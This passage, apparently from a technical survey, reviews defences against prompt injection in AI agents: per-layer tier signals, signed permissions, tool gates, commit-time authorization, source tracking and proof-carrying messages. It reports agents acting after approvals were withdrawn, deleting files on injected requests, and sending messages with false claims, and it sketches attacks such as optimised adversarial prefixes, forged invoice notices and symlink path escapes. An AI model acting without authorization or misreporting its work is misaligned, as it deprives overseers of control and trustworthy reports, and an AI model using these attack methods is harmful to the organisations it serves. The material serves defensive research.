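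Kariyappa and Suh address this problem by adding the tier again at every layer, a method they call Augmented Intermediate Representations (AIR). Each layer *j* has its own table *S(j)* of tier vectors, and the model adds the right one before the layer does its work:

v′(i, j) = v(i, j) + S(j)[k(i)]

They also add a tier vector after the last layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, three tiers add 33 × 3 × 4,096 parameters, or about 400,000 (0.005 per cent of the model).

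Unlike the ASIDE experiments, theirs included injections in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to give the correct answer to each attacked prompt, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it to prefer that answer to the one the attacker wanted. After either kind of training, four standard attacks succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time with delimiters, ISE or AIR.

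A stronger attack gave different results. It used the model's parameters to search for 100 tokens that, when placed in front of an injected command, made the model more likely to print "hacked!". Let *D′* be the text that the attacker adds to the data. The search tries to minimise:

L(D′) = −log P("hacked!" | instructions, data, D′)

The researchers ran this search for 208 prompts and calculated the success rates from the probability that the model gave to the phrase.

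| Model | Training | Delimiters | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SFT | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | DPO | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SFT | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | DPO | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

AIR had the lowest rate in every row. Kariyappa and Suh report that it reduced successful attacks by a factor of at least 1.6 compared with the best alternative, but in the last row the factor is only 1.4. The SFT and DPO results are not directly comparable, because the search ran for 50 steps against the SFT models and 200 against the DPO models. DPO had lower rates in eight of the nine comparisons despite the longer search.

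ISE reduced attacks on the two larger models in this study but made little difference in the ASIDE study. The injections in this study's training data may explain the difference, because they made the tier vectors useful during training. Neither study compared ASIDE with AIR, so it is unclear whether ASIDE's lasting rotation at the input works as well as AIR's repeated signal.

### Why a correct signal can lose

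The attacker cannot change the tier list, but the model's answer depends on the text as well. In a simplified picture, the text adds some pressure *b* to obey an instruction, and the low-tier signal subtracts an amount *c*:

log-odds of obeying = b(text) − c(tier)

Training makes *c* larger. The attacker then looks for wording that makes *b* larger still, as the search for 100 tokens did. That search took about 30 minutes per prompt on one graphics processor. It needs the model's parameters, which anyone can download for an open-weight model, so the hotel could run it on its own computer and paste the result into the invoice. An attacker without the parameters could still try different styles, since the work by Ye and colleagues on role confusion suggests that models use style as evidence of who is speaking.

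Qwen's internal vectors contain much larger numbers than Llama's, and the tier vectors initially had too little effect on them. Kariyappa and Suh improved the defence by starting with tier vectors five times as large. They state that AIR offers no formal guarantee and that unusual or more advanced attacks might still succeed.

The company would also need a model with a separate level for each tier its gateway verifies. ASIDE distinguishes only instructions from data, and Zverev and colleagues leave further levels to future work. AIR gives system and user instructions the same level, so its signal would separate the invoice from the employee's request, but not her request from finance's 500-euro limit. If she typed that she was the system administrator, her words would have the same tier vector as the developer prompt.

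These methods change the model and the software that runs it, so a company that uses someone else's model over the internet cannot add them itself. It can send a verified tier only in a form that the provider accepts, which is usually a role. Both studies tested single exchanges rather than agents that make many tool calls. An agent's own notes and plans would also need tiers, and the model would have to keep respecting them after thousands of tokens.

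### Checking a signature inside the model

Peh argues that models should never do cryptographic work, because they process tokens probabilistically and verification needs an exact answer. An ordinary model asked to verify signatures in place of the gateway might write a convincing verdict without doing the calculation. In Peh's design, even future models trained on fenced prompts would leave the signatures to the gateway and learn only to respect the labels.

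An engineer could in principle set some of a model's parameters by hand so that it checked signatures exactly. A transformer, the usual design for language models, is a large arithmetic circuit, and a signature check is also arithmetic. But the check has many steps that depend on earlier ones. For example, the hash function SHA-256 processes each 64-byte block in 64 successive rounds, while Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers. The engineer would probably have to add layers or make the model write out intermediate results. The circuit would also have to convert tokens back into the exact bytes that finance signed.

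Key management would be harder as well. If the public keys were part of the model's parameters, the company would have to update the model whenever it revoked a key. The circuit would also need the harness to supply the current time and a list of used nonces. The circuit could not protect against whoever runs the model, since someone with access to the parameters could remove it.

Even a perfect circuit would produce its result as a number in one of the model's vectors. Later layers would combine that number with the rest of their input, as they do with AIR's tier vectors, and the model would still have to learn to prioritize it.

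## Checking authority at the tool call

Even a model that usually respects verified tiers will sometimes follow the false notice. But the payments agent's call to transfer 4,800 euros to a new account is only text until the harness runs it. Before that happens, a tool gate can compare the call with what someone in authority has permitted. This check does not depend on why the model produced the call, so the gate can block a call that was not permitted whether the cause was a forged role tag, a persuasive style or a mistake.

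### Permissions that travel with the request

*Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025) attaches the user's current permissions to each request. The user's device appends a block containing a permission and a public key between two delimiters. The permission can be a single level, such as 1 for reading and 2 for changing data, or a list of the tools the user may currently use. The permission depends on the user's situation, so someone who has not entered a password in the last five minutes might get only a low level. The model generates tool calls as usual, and the server runs only those the permission covers. The server can refuse the rest or ask the user for further verification.

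In one of Chan's scenarios, a user asks for a sandwich recipe from a website, and the page contains an instruction to email the user's password to a stranger. The permission covers fetching the page but not sending email, so the email call fails. In the expenses example, a request to summarise the hotel invoice could carry read-only permission, so the false notice could not cause a payment. A request to pay the invoice would need permission to pay, which the notice could exploit. Chan accepts that the method cannot stop a harmful action that the permissions allow. A capability token limited to one payee and 500 euros would leave the attacker less to exploit.

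The cryptographic check in this design has a gap. The server looks up the private key for the stated permission and tests whether it matches the public key in the block. Public keys are not secret, so if this is the whole check, anyone who has seen a block with a high permission could copy it into their own request. A signature over the permission, the request, the session and an expiry would prevent that. With *P* as the set of permitted calls and *s* as the signature on this record *r*, the gate would allow a call only if:

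Verify(pk, r, s) = accept and call ∈ P

The login service would also be a safer signer than the user's device. Chan includes malicious users among the threats, and a malicious user may control the device that sets the permission.

### A policy at every tool

*Authenticated Workflows* keeps the permissions out of the request. Rajagopalan and Rao have the calling agent sign each call together with the identifier of the policy that governs it:

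s = Sign(sk, arguments || policy identifier)

A program called a policy enforcement point sits in front of every tool and makes three checks:

1. It verifies the signature with the caller's public key, which it gets from a registry.
2. It confirms that nobody has substituted a different policy.
3. It fetches the company's policies and the tool's own policy, combines them, and tests the call against the result.

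Under the published algorithm for authenticated prompts, a hijacked planner could supply a looser policy. The enforcement point prevents this by getting the policies from a protected store.

Administrators write the policies in a language called MAPL. In simplified form, a policy for the expenses assistant might look like this:

```
policy_id:         finance:payments
extends:           company:base
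resources:         tool:pay
denied_resources:  payee:new
constraints:       amount <= 500
                   attestations: receipt_checked
```

The "extends" line makes the finance policy inherit every restriction in the company's base policy. Policies combine by the same rule as authenticated prompts, so each added policy can only narrow what a caller may do. The last line requires a signed attestation of an earlier step, here the receipt check.

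In an example from Rajagopalan and Rao, a poisoned document leads a model to request a file of credentials. The agent did make the request, so its signature is valid, but the policy blocks the call because it denies every path containing the word "credential". The signature identifies the caller, which lets the gate choose the right policy, but the protection depends on what that policy forbids.

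Rajagopalan and Rao claim that *M* users and *N* tools need on the order of log M + N policies, compared with M × N rules. The logarithm gives the number of levels in the organisation, which is smaller than the number of groups. A company of 4,096 people in groups of eight has four levels but 585 groups (512 + 64 + 8 + 1), and each group might need its own policy. Even 585 policies would be far fewer than one rule for each pair of user and tool.

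A missing policy is a more serious problem, because the system treats it as no restriction. If someone forgot to install the payment tool's policy, its ban on new payees would not be enforced, and no error would appear. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the usual convention of refusing any access that the policy does not explicitly allow.

The system blocked every attack in 174 test cases and raised no false alarms. These cases covered 11 attack patterns in 18 variants, which Rajagopalan and Rao repeated across different agent frameworks and settings. They state that users must supply the policies, so the tests show that the gate enforces a suitable policy once someone has written it. Signing a call took about 0.10 milliseconds, and verifying it took 0.09 milliseconds. The whole check took less than a millisecond, unless an administrator added an optional check by a language model, which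 took 150 to 500 milliseconds.

By default, the enforcement point runs in the same process as the agent's software. Rajagopalan and Rao assume that an attacker who controls the application cannot alter or bypass the enforcement point. This is a strong assumption for an agent that can write and run its own programs. An enforcement point on the bank's server would be harder to bypass, because the money cannot move without going through that server.

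A gate also needs tool calls it can interpret. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent operating a web browser may produce only clicks and keystrokes, and a gate cannot apply a rule about payments to a click at a certain point on the screen. They describe ceLLMate, a system that checks the browser's messages to the website instead, because these show more clearly what the agent is doing.

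### A sandbox test of both gates

Leong tested a gateway for memory records together with a tool gate for deletions. The gateway checked each record's MAC, age and nonce. Before calling the model, the harness issued any capability tokens the scenario required and never showed them to the model. When the model tried to delete something, the tool gate compared the path in the call with the token's scope. Permitted deletions ran on a real directory tree, and Leong compared the files before and after each trial so that the results did not depend on the gate's log.

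The test had nine scenarios, with 50 trials each on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table combines the five scenarios that tested the gateway and splits the one with a limited token.

| Scenario | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, expired, replayed or unsigned record | 750 | The gateway refused every record |
| Validly signed record asks for a deletion, no token | 150 | The tool gate denied all 123 attempts |
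| Validly signed record asks for a deletion outside the token's scope | 108 | The tool gate denied all 83 attempts aimed outside the scope, and 3 that named no path |
| Validly signed record asks for a deletion inside the token's scope | 42 | The model deleted files in 31 trials |
| Legitimate deletion with a token | 150 | The model deleted at least one file in 120 trials |
| Legitimate request to list or archive files | 150 | The model made at least one tool call in 146 trials |

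No trial removed a file outside a token's scope. Of the 83 attempts to do so, 28 named another location directly and 21 used "../" to climb out of the permitted folder. The other 34 went through a symbolic link inside the permitted folder. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to another location, so a check that looked only at the text of the path would have allowed all 34. The gate denied them because it followed the link before comparing the location with the scope. According to Leong's replay of the model's calls, the text-only check would have led to a deletion outside the scope in 28 trials.

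The 31 deletions inside the scope happened even though both gates worked correctly. A legitimate tool had signed a record containing the attacker's request, and the model already held a token that covered the target. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each complied in all 14 trials, and Claude Sonnet 5 complied in 3 of 14. The token described what the agent could delete, but the gate had no evidence of whether anyone wanted the deletion.

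### How to read the sandbox results

Leong calls this a test of correctness, not an estimate of robustness. The gateway made its 750 refusals by fixed rules, before calling a model. A program that compares MACs correctly will reject a wrong MAC every time, so repeating the test adds little evidence. The tests with a token used only 16 different attack texts, and the attacker did not adapt them after a refusal. If the 83 denied attempts were independent, we could be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate was below 3.5 per cent, but they are far from independent because they reused the same texts.

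The prototype's checks also had gaps. Gemini made three calls to a code-execution tool that the gate did not cover. They did no harm because the sandbox returned a dummy result, but a real tool would have run without a check. The file-listing tool did not restrict the path it received. The harness also gave the model the original message instead of the text from the verified record. The test therefore shows that rejected records stay out of the model's input, but not that the model receives exactly the bytes the gateway authenticated. Leong did not test stolen keys or tokens, or simultaneous requests that might exploit the delay between a check and the action.

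A separate set of attacks found a flaw in the age check. A record dated 600 seconds in the future passed because its calculated age was negative, and therefore below the 300-second maximum. The gateway now rejects records dated more than five seconds ahead. Exploiting the flaw would have required a valid signing key, so it did not let outsiders forge records, but an authorized program could have used it to make an order that stayed valid longer than the rules allowed. Leong lists 473 attacks in this set, but only 33 tested the checks. The other 440 never reached the gate, and Leong counted them as blocked because of the system's design.

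The success rate for legitimate deletions, 120 in 150, needs a similar correction. A limit on response length appears to have caused most of the failures, rather than the gates or the models blocking the task. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for 25 of the 30 failures, succeeding in only 25 of its 50 trials. Leong had limited each model response to 500 tokens. When he repeated the test with the same limit, Claude succeeded in 26 of 50 trials, and the limit cut off at least one response in 33. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it succeeded in 49.

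The higher limit raised the three models' combined total to 144 of 150. It also raised harmful deletions inside the scope from 31 to 36 of 42, because Claude completed more of those too. Success meant deleting at least one permitted file. When Leong required the model to delete every file in the requested location, GPT-5.1 completed 21 of 50 tasks, Claude 17 and Gemini 40.

### Removing unsigned text

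A gateway can reduce the number of harmful calls that reach the tool gate by removing unsigned text first. Leong simulated this on 37 models with four kinds of attack, which arrived through a retrieved memory, a tool's output, a task queue, or a single memory update after two harmless turns. Each model received a prepared conversation and gave one response. In half the conditions, a notice that verification had failed replaced the unsigned text. No program checked a signature, so the experiment measured the effect of removing the text, not the effect of cryptography.

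| Company | Models | Attack success with the text | Attack success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 65.1% | 4.8% |
| Google | 10 | 43.7% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 37 | 45.2% | 2.5% |

Removal reduced the success rate to zero on every model for attacks in a retrieved memory or a tool's output. The remaining 2.5 per cent came from the other two kinds of attack. In one of them, the attacker's text was gone, but an ordinary request to "proceed with the scheduled maintenance" remained in the conversation, and that was enough for GPT-4.1-mini, a permissive model, to make the forbidden call every time. A tool gate would have stopped these calls unless the model held a suitable token.

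The 41,455 responses came from only 44 different prompts, so they are better evidence of how consistently each model answered than of how well removal works against new attacks. The results for Anthropic's models are also hard to interpret because Leong did not test whether those models would make the same tool call for a legitimate request. They may have tended not to use the tool at all.

Removing all unsigned text would also remove the hotel invoice. In another of Leong's tests, a filter that blocked text by its source cut attack success from 18.5 per cent to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate request from a user or a tool for a privileged action. The company still needs to check the actions that result from documents the agent has to read.

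### Permission can lapse before the action

A correct check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose finance approves a 900-euro hotel payment at 10.00, and the payments agent verifies the approval at 10.05. Finance withdraws the approval at 10.06, and the agent sends the payment at 10.07. The signature is still valid and the approval has not expired, but finance no longer authorizes the payment.

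*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, something changed between the approval and the action. For example, OpenClaw asked the user to approve running a script, then ran it after someone had rewritten it. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product did. For example, Claude Code let a user approve one fixed version of a plugin and could then install the latest version from a branch with the same name. The companies have fixed all 17 problems.

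The proposed remedy, commit-time authorization, is to check permission at the moment the action takes effect. At least one approval then has to meet five conditions:

1. It is still in force and names this exact action.
2. The facts it relied on, such as the version of the invoice, have not changed.
3. Any required earlier steps are complete.
4. The request matches the approved action, including its target and contents.
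5. The task that produced the request has not been cancelled or replaced.

The same approval has to meet all five. Suppose finance approves version 1 of the hotel invoice, and the hotel then sends a corrected version 2. Finance approves version 2 but later withdraws that approval, leaving the first one in force. A gate that checks each condition separately would find an approval that is still in force and an approval for the current version. It would allow the payment, although no valid approval covers version 2. With *J* as an approval and *k* as a condition, the correct rule and the faulty one differ only in their order:

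correct: there is a J such that, for every k, J meets k

faulty: for every k, there is a J such that J meets k

Signatures alone don't prevent this error, because both approvals are genuine. Santos-Grueiro requires each piece of evidence to identify the approval it belongs to, so a gate cannot combine evidence from different approvals.

The check and the action must also happen in a single operation, for example while the payment service has locked the record. Otherwise finance could withdraw the approval between the two. This is easy if one service holds both the approvals and the money, but a bank cannot lock the company's list of approvals. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a signed reservation, which the bank can use once for one exact payment within a limited time. If a reservation lasts τ and each clock is within ε of the true time, the payment can happen at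 most τ + 2ε after the approval service issues the reservation. With a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, finance may be unable to stop the payment for up to 32 seconds.

### Whether agents notice a withdrawn approval

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice such a change. The agents' instructions allowed an action only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. In each trial, the approval or one of the conditions changed partway through the task. The agent received either no signal, a written notice, or access to a tool that reported the current status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without authorization when no gate stopped it.

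| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer trials because Anthropic's service refused the others. Some failures in the first column were unavoidable because the agent had no way to learn that the approval was no longer in effect. But the agent could have discovered 14 of the 36 changes with its ordinary tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol still acted without authorization in 8 of those 14 cases and Sonnet in 9. A clear notice worked well on the three strongest models. Only GPT-5.6 Sol, of the five models, used the status tool consistently.

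When a gate repeated the check at the moment of the action, no unauthorized change took effect. That follows from the design, because the gate and the scoring applied the same rule. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In the 42 trials where an authorized way to finish the task remained, GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30, Fable in 29 and Qwen in only 9.

In a coding experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs and published the results. Without a final permission check, the agents published to the live system in all 12 trials after the owner had withdrawn approval. With the check, they never did, and in 11 of 12 trials they published to a test system for which they had separate permission. The added software took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler direct check, out of a total of about 50 milliseconds.

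Ordinary benchmarks can miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro added withdrawn approvals to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The benchmark's scorer checks only the final state of a database, so it gave full credit for unauthorized changes.

### Tracking sources without signatures

The gates described so far check a call's permissions. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, also track where each value in the call came from. They do this inside one trust domain, so they need no signatures.

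CaMeL divides the work between two models. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes it, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan, while a quarantined model reads outside text but cannot call tools. For "please pay my hotel invoice", the plan might be this short program:

```
invoice = read_invoice(7316)
amount  = quarantined_model("What is the total?", invoice)
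pay(hotel_account, amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program and records the source of every value. The false notice cannot add a payment to a new account, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the invoice. The notice could still make the quarantined model return "4,800". CaMeL therefore checks a policy before each tool call, and the policy could refuse any amount above 500 euros that came from an invoice.

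FIDES labels each value with how much the system trusts it and who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes how FIDES stores untrusted values as variables, so the planning model receives a name such as "invoice_1" instead of the text. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the main difference from CaMeL is that a FIDES planner can open a variable and read it, whereas a CaMeL plan cannot depend on text that the agent finds during the task. Once the FIDES planner reads an untrusted variable, its whole context becomes untrusted and the system blocks some later actions. FIDES therefore suits tasks such as "do what the email says".

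### How well the two systems work

Both systems limit attacks but make agents less useful, and later studies disagree about how much less. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. For FIDES, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found a much larger drop in task completion with a GPT-4o agent on the same benchmark. When there was no attack, the agent completed 33.2 per cent of tasks under a FIDES policy, 62.5 per cent under a policy based on the source of each value, and 83.7 per cent with AgentDojo's built-in defence alone.

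*APPA* (2026), which proposes a newer system for controlling information flow, also found that FIDES blocked a lot of legitimate work. Under the paper's more disruptive test conditions, APPA completed 69.2 to 76.7 per cent of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 35.8 to 45.0 per cent for one version of FIDES. These figures apply to the configurations tested, not to every policy FIDES could enforce.

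APPA's evaluation leaves out AgentDojo because current frontier models already resist its standard injections without any defence. Those injections are too weak to compare defences, but stronger attacks on the same tasks still work. Edelman and colleagues got high success rates with forged role tags.

Token use depends on how often the system calls the planning model. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied both designs to agents that operate a computer screen, and reported extra token use of 1.88 times that of the undefended agent for CaMeL and 29.6 times for FIDES. The FIDES version called the planner at every step with the full history, while the CaMeL version called it once. Some attacks that changed what was on the screen still succeeded, because they altered the data the plan used without changing the plan.

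*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) achieved usefulness similar to CaMeL's with a single ordinary agent, which suggests that CaMeL's division into two models is not essential. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's defences and argues for a formally verified interpreter. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the paper's own agent needed weaker protection for some kinds of task.

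### When a value leaves the trust domain

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had placed an instruction in the applicant database to email the same data to an outside address. The first two agents handled the database text as untrusted data. The orchestrator then inserted the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the attacker's instruction and wrote a plan that included the email.

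The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, along with their source labels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran it separately and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The small difference between the last two figures means the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the weakness. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

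If one company runs all three agents, multi-CaMeL can pass the labels over an ordinary secure connection. If the payments agent belongs to the bank, the company could sign each value together with its source, for example "480 euros, from the invoice for claim 7316" and "account number, from the supplier register". The bank could then refuse any payment whose account number came from an invoice, and could later prove which source the company had stated. It would still have to trust the company's software to track sources correctly.

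Signatures could also give these systems a better reason to trust some outside data. Without them, the systems treat every invoice as outside data, whoever sent it. If the hotel signed its invoices and the supplier register held its public key, the interpreter could label the amount as coming from that hotel. A policy could then allow payment only to the account registered for the signer. A forged invoice in the hotel's name would fail the signature check, and an intruder who signed it with another supplier's key could not direct the money to an account of their choosing.

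## What a valid signature does not establish

If a hotel signs an invoice for 480 euros, the company it bills can prove that the hotel asked for that amount, but not that the room cost that much. Similarly, a signature on an instruction can prove that the signer issued it, but not that the claims in it are true. A payments agent that acts on a signed instruction relies on four separate claims.

| Claim | What can support it | How it can fail while every check passes |
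|---|---|---|
| Origin: this principal sent the text | A signature | An intruder has signed with a stolen key |
| Authority: the principal may command at this tier | A registry of keys and tiers | A manager moved from finance to sales last week, and nobody has updated the registry |
| Truth: what the text says is so | Independent evidence | A manager signs that she has checked the receipt, but the receipt is for another stay |
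| Intent: the principal wants this action now | A fresh confirmation | Finance approves 900 euros for a conference hotel, the organisers cancel the conference, and nobody withdraws the approval |

Checking the conference approval again at the moment of payment would not help, because it is still in force.

A valid signature at a given tier also does not show that the sender is permitted to make a particular request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a user who logs in properly and asks an assistant for every employee's salary. A gateway would accept her request at user tier, although she has no right to see the data. If the assistant has access to the personnel database for its own work and uses it to answer her, she gets around the restriction.

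Computer scientists have logics for reasoning about such cases, which separate what someone says from what follows from it. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, cite a rule in which *A* is a principal, *s* a statement, and ⊃ means "implies":

A controls s ≡ (A says s) ⊃ s

A signature is evidence that *A* says *s*. To conclude *s*, the receiver also needs a reason to believe that *A* controls *s*. Finance controls the spending limit, so the limit becomes 900 euros when finance says so. The hotel does not control the limit, and no signature can make it true that a guest slept there on Tuesday.

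### Signed falsehoods

Louck and colleagues tested what happens when a valid signature accompanies a false statement. A coding agent had to choose between two software packages. One package's publisher, writing under its own account, had falsely said in the package description that development of the rival had stopped. The description contained no instruction, and nobody had forged anything. The agent chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72 cases. With a valid signature attached, it still did so in 69, and in half its replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

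Results varied widely by model. With thirteen other agents, the false claim succeeded in 50.7 per cent of decisions. With the original agent, it succeeded 72 times out of 72, and labelling every description as its publisher's own statement did not change this, because the agent repeated the label and then relied on the claim anyway.

The proposed remedy is to check standing, meaning whether a speaker is entitled to make claims about a given subject. A publisher may describe its own package but may not declare a rival's package dead. Software can check standing by looking up who owns the package, without determining whether the claim is true. When this check decided which packages the agent could consider, it stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had succeeded without it and changed none of 348 honest choices.

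In the expenses example, the false notice would fail such a check because the hotel has no authority to announce finance's rules, but an inflated price for the hotel's own room would pass.

### Hardy's confused deputy

A trusted service can also give a false statement more authority than its source had. Norm Hardy described the general problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one user chose the billing file in that directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

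*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) turns this into a definition. Let Priv(X) be everything that *X* may do. A user *U* confuses a deputy *D* into performing an action *a* if:

1. a ∉ Priv(U)
2. a ∈ Priv(D)
3. *U* sends *D* a request
4. *D* performs *a* as a result

Suppose a service imports documents into the assistant's memory and signs each entry so that the gateway will accept it. The hotel cannot sign entries itself, but it sends the invoice with the false notice, and the service signs it. All four conditions hold, even though nobody has stolen a key and the service works as designed. Signed records led models to delete files this way in 31 of 42 of Leong's trials.

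The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, with no way to determine which applied to each file name. If users had been required to pass a permission with each file name, the attack would have failed, because this user had no permission for the billing file. Hardy's subtitle, "or why capabilities might have been invented", refers to this solution. The signing service can apply the same idea by signing the statement "this text came from the hotel, at data tier", so that the entry carries only the hotel's authority.

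*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email asks for a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own permission is read-only. The finance agent presents a valid credential and the payment goes through. The payment service can authenticate the finance agent but cannot detect that the request came from an email. Permissions that can only narrow from one agent to the next would prevent this, provided the orchestrator cannot omit them.

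### Proof-Carrying Messages

Some claims are easier to check because they concern something an agent did. Suppose the planning agent tells the payments agent that a finance manager approved 900 euros for claim 7316. The planner's own signature would prove only that the planner said so. In Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), the protocol that Ghosh published in October 2026, the planner has to attach records that it could not have written:

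1. Before each tool call, the planner asks a signer, a service outside its control. The signer decides whether to allow the call and records the decision in a log. If a person has to approve the call, the signer also records the question and the answer.
2. When the planner writes its message, it attaches the records that support each claim, with Merkle proofs that they are in the log.
3. The signer confirms who is sending the message and signs all of it, including the attached records. It does not check the claims.
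4. The payments agent's software checks the signature, proofs and records, and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed.

An agent's own report never proves a claim. If the planner reports that a tool call succeeded, that claim is proven only if a separate trusted program ran the tool and recorded the result.

This version of PCM covers four kinds of claim: a test suite passed, a person approved a call, the agent reached an internet host, or the agent wrote a file. Proof of approval requires three linked records: the approval, the question it answered, and the decision that describes the call. An early draft required only the approval, which was unsafe because agents name their own calls. An agent could name a harmless file-reading call "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and present that as approval of a refund.

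Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real program runs, and 712 of the messages contained lies. The table compares PCM with models of existing protocols, including AP2's purchase mandates and SCITT, a standard for proving that a record is in a log.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond plain A2A | 712 |
| Signed web requests with replay checks (RFC 9421) | 682 |
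| The PCM signer's signature, without the evidence | 643 |
| SCITT | 550 |
| AP2 | 504 |
| RFC 9421, SCITT and AP2 together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

PCM rejected 626 of the lies and marked 76 as unproven. All 10 it accepted relied on outdated evidence. In five, the agent cited a passing test run, although the test suite had since failed after a later code change. In the other five, the agent cited a version of a file that it had since overwritten. The records were genuine, and a PCM claim covers only whether something happened, not whether it is still true.

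The comparison favours PCM because Ghosh chose the kinds of lies and modelled the other protocols from their specifications, after seeing PCM's results. AP2 covers purchases, so it could not have caught lies about tests or files. The results still show that adding signatures from several protocols leaves many claims without evidence.

PCM also missed two of the four targets that Ghosh had set in advance. It was supposed to accept no lies and to prove at least 99 per cent of honest claims, but it proved only 76 of 78. In the other two cases, the agent had reached a web host, which replied that the page did not exist. PCM treated this reply as a failure to reach the host.

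The tests also showed that a valid approval may not cover the requested action. An earlier version of PCM left receivers to compare the approved action with the requested one, so a receiver that relied on PCM's verdict alone would accept approval of a $5 refund as approval of a $50 refund. Ghosh added a check that the approval covers the current request.

A receiver can reject old records to reduce the problem of outdated evidence. Ghosh has also designed a later version in which an agent must attach every record since the event it cites, which adds about one kilobyte per record. Even then, the receiver would have to trust the signer, and a passing test suite might test nothing important. PCM could prove that the manager approved 900 euros, but not that she read the invoice or that the employee stayed at the hotel.

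Ghosh suggests labelling each claim for the receiving model as proven or only the sender's word. The labelling result from Louck and colleagues suggests that such labels may have little effect on the model, so the software should block actions that depend on unproven claims.

### Separating speaking, authorizing and acting

A company can also divide authority so that one false approval is not enough. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an unapproved $100 expense claim that an agent presents as approved. The paper specifies separately who can deliver messages, authorize a payment and call the payment tool. An agent can then forward an approval without being able to give one.

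The tool accepts a proof only if it names the right action, is recent and has signatures from a permitted group of approvers. Let *Q* be such a group. The size of the smallest one is the authority cut:

κ = min |Q|

The cut κ is 1 if a single approver is enough and 2 if the rule requires any two out of three. If the approvers hold independent keys and the honest ones never sign unsupported claims, an attacker must compromise at least κ of them to get a false claim accepted. If each of three approvers had an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two were would be 3(0.01)² − 2(0.01)³, or about 0.03 per cent. This calculation would not apply if all three relied on the same forged invoice.

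Zhu and colleagues tested four models on 48 tasks in which the proof was invalid and the claim was false. Llama 4 Maverick requested the protected action in 54.2 per cent of trials, Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1 per cent, GPT-5.4 in 0.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The tool's program rejects every invalid proof, so it carried out none of these requests. The check therefore worked, but Llama 4 Maverick and Nemotron 3 Super depended on it to block the action in about half of their trials.

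Another experiment used 80 tasks and gave the attacker control of some of the approvers. The false claim led to an action only when the attacker controlled enough approvers to meet the rule, and then it always did. The main test used only Llama because Claude and Nemotron had failed a preliminary behavior check. The result therefore confirms how the rule works but provides little evidence about models in general.

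Showing a model more evidence of authority made it more willing to act but did not help it tell false claims from true ones. In a smaller study, authenticated delegation raised the rate at which Claude and Nemotron chose the protected action by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false, and by about as much when it was true.

Requiring more approvers may also make a model less likely to take justified actions. Under the two-out-of-three rule, Claude chose the protected action in only 0.8 per cent of the cases where it was justified.

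### Asking another model to judge

A company could instead use a second model to check whether an instruction still matches the original request. Rajagopalan and Rao offer such a check for authenticated prompts. But the second model has to interpret text that an attacker may have influenced. Louck and colleagues explain why checking whether an action serves the user's goal misses false premises. Installing a package serves a request to install one, even if a false claim determined which package the agent chose. Paying account 3321 likewise appears to serve the employee's request to pay the hotel if the second model treats the invoice as accurate.

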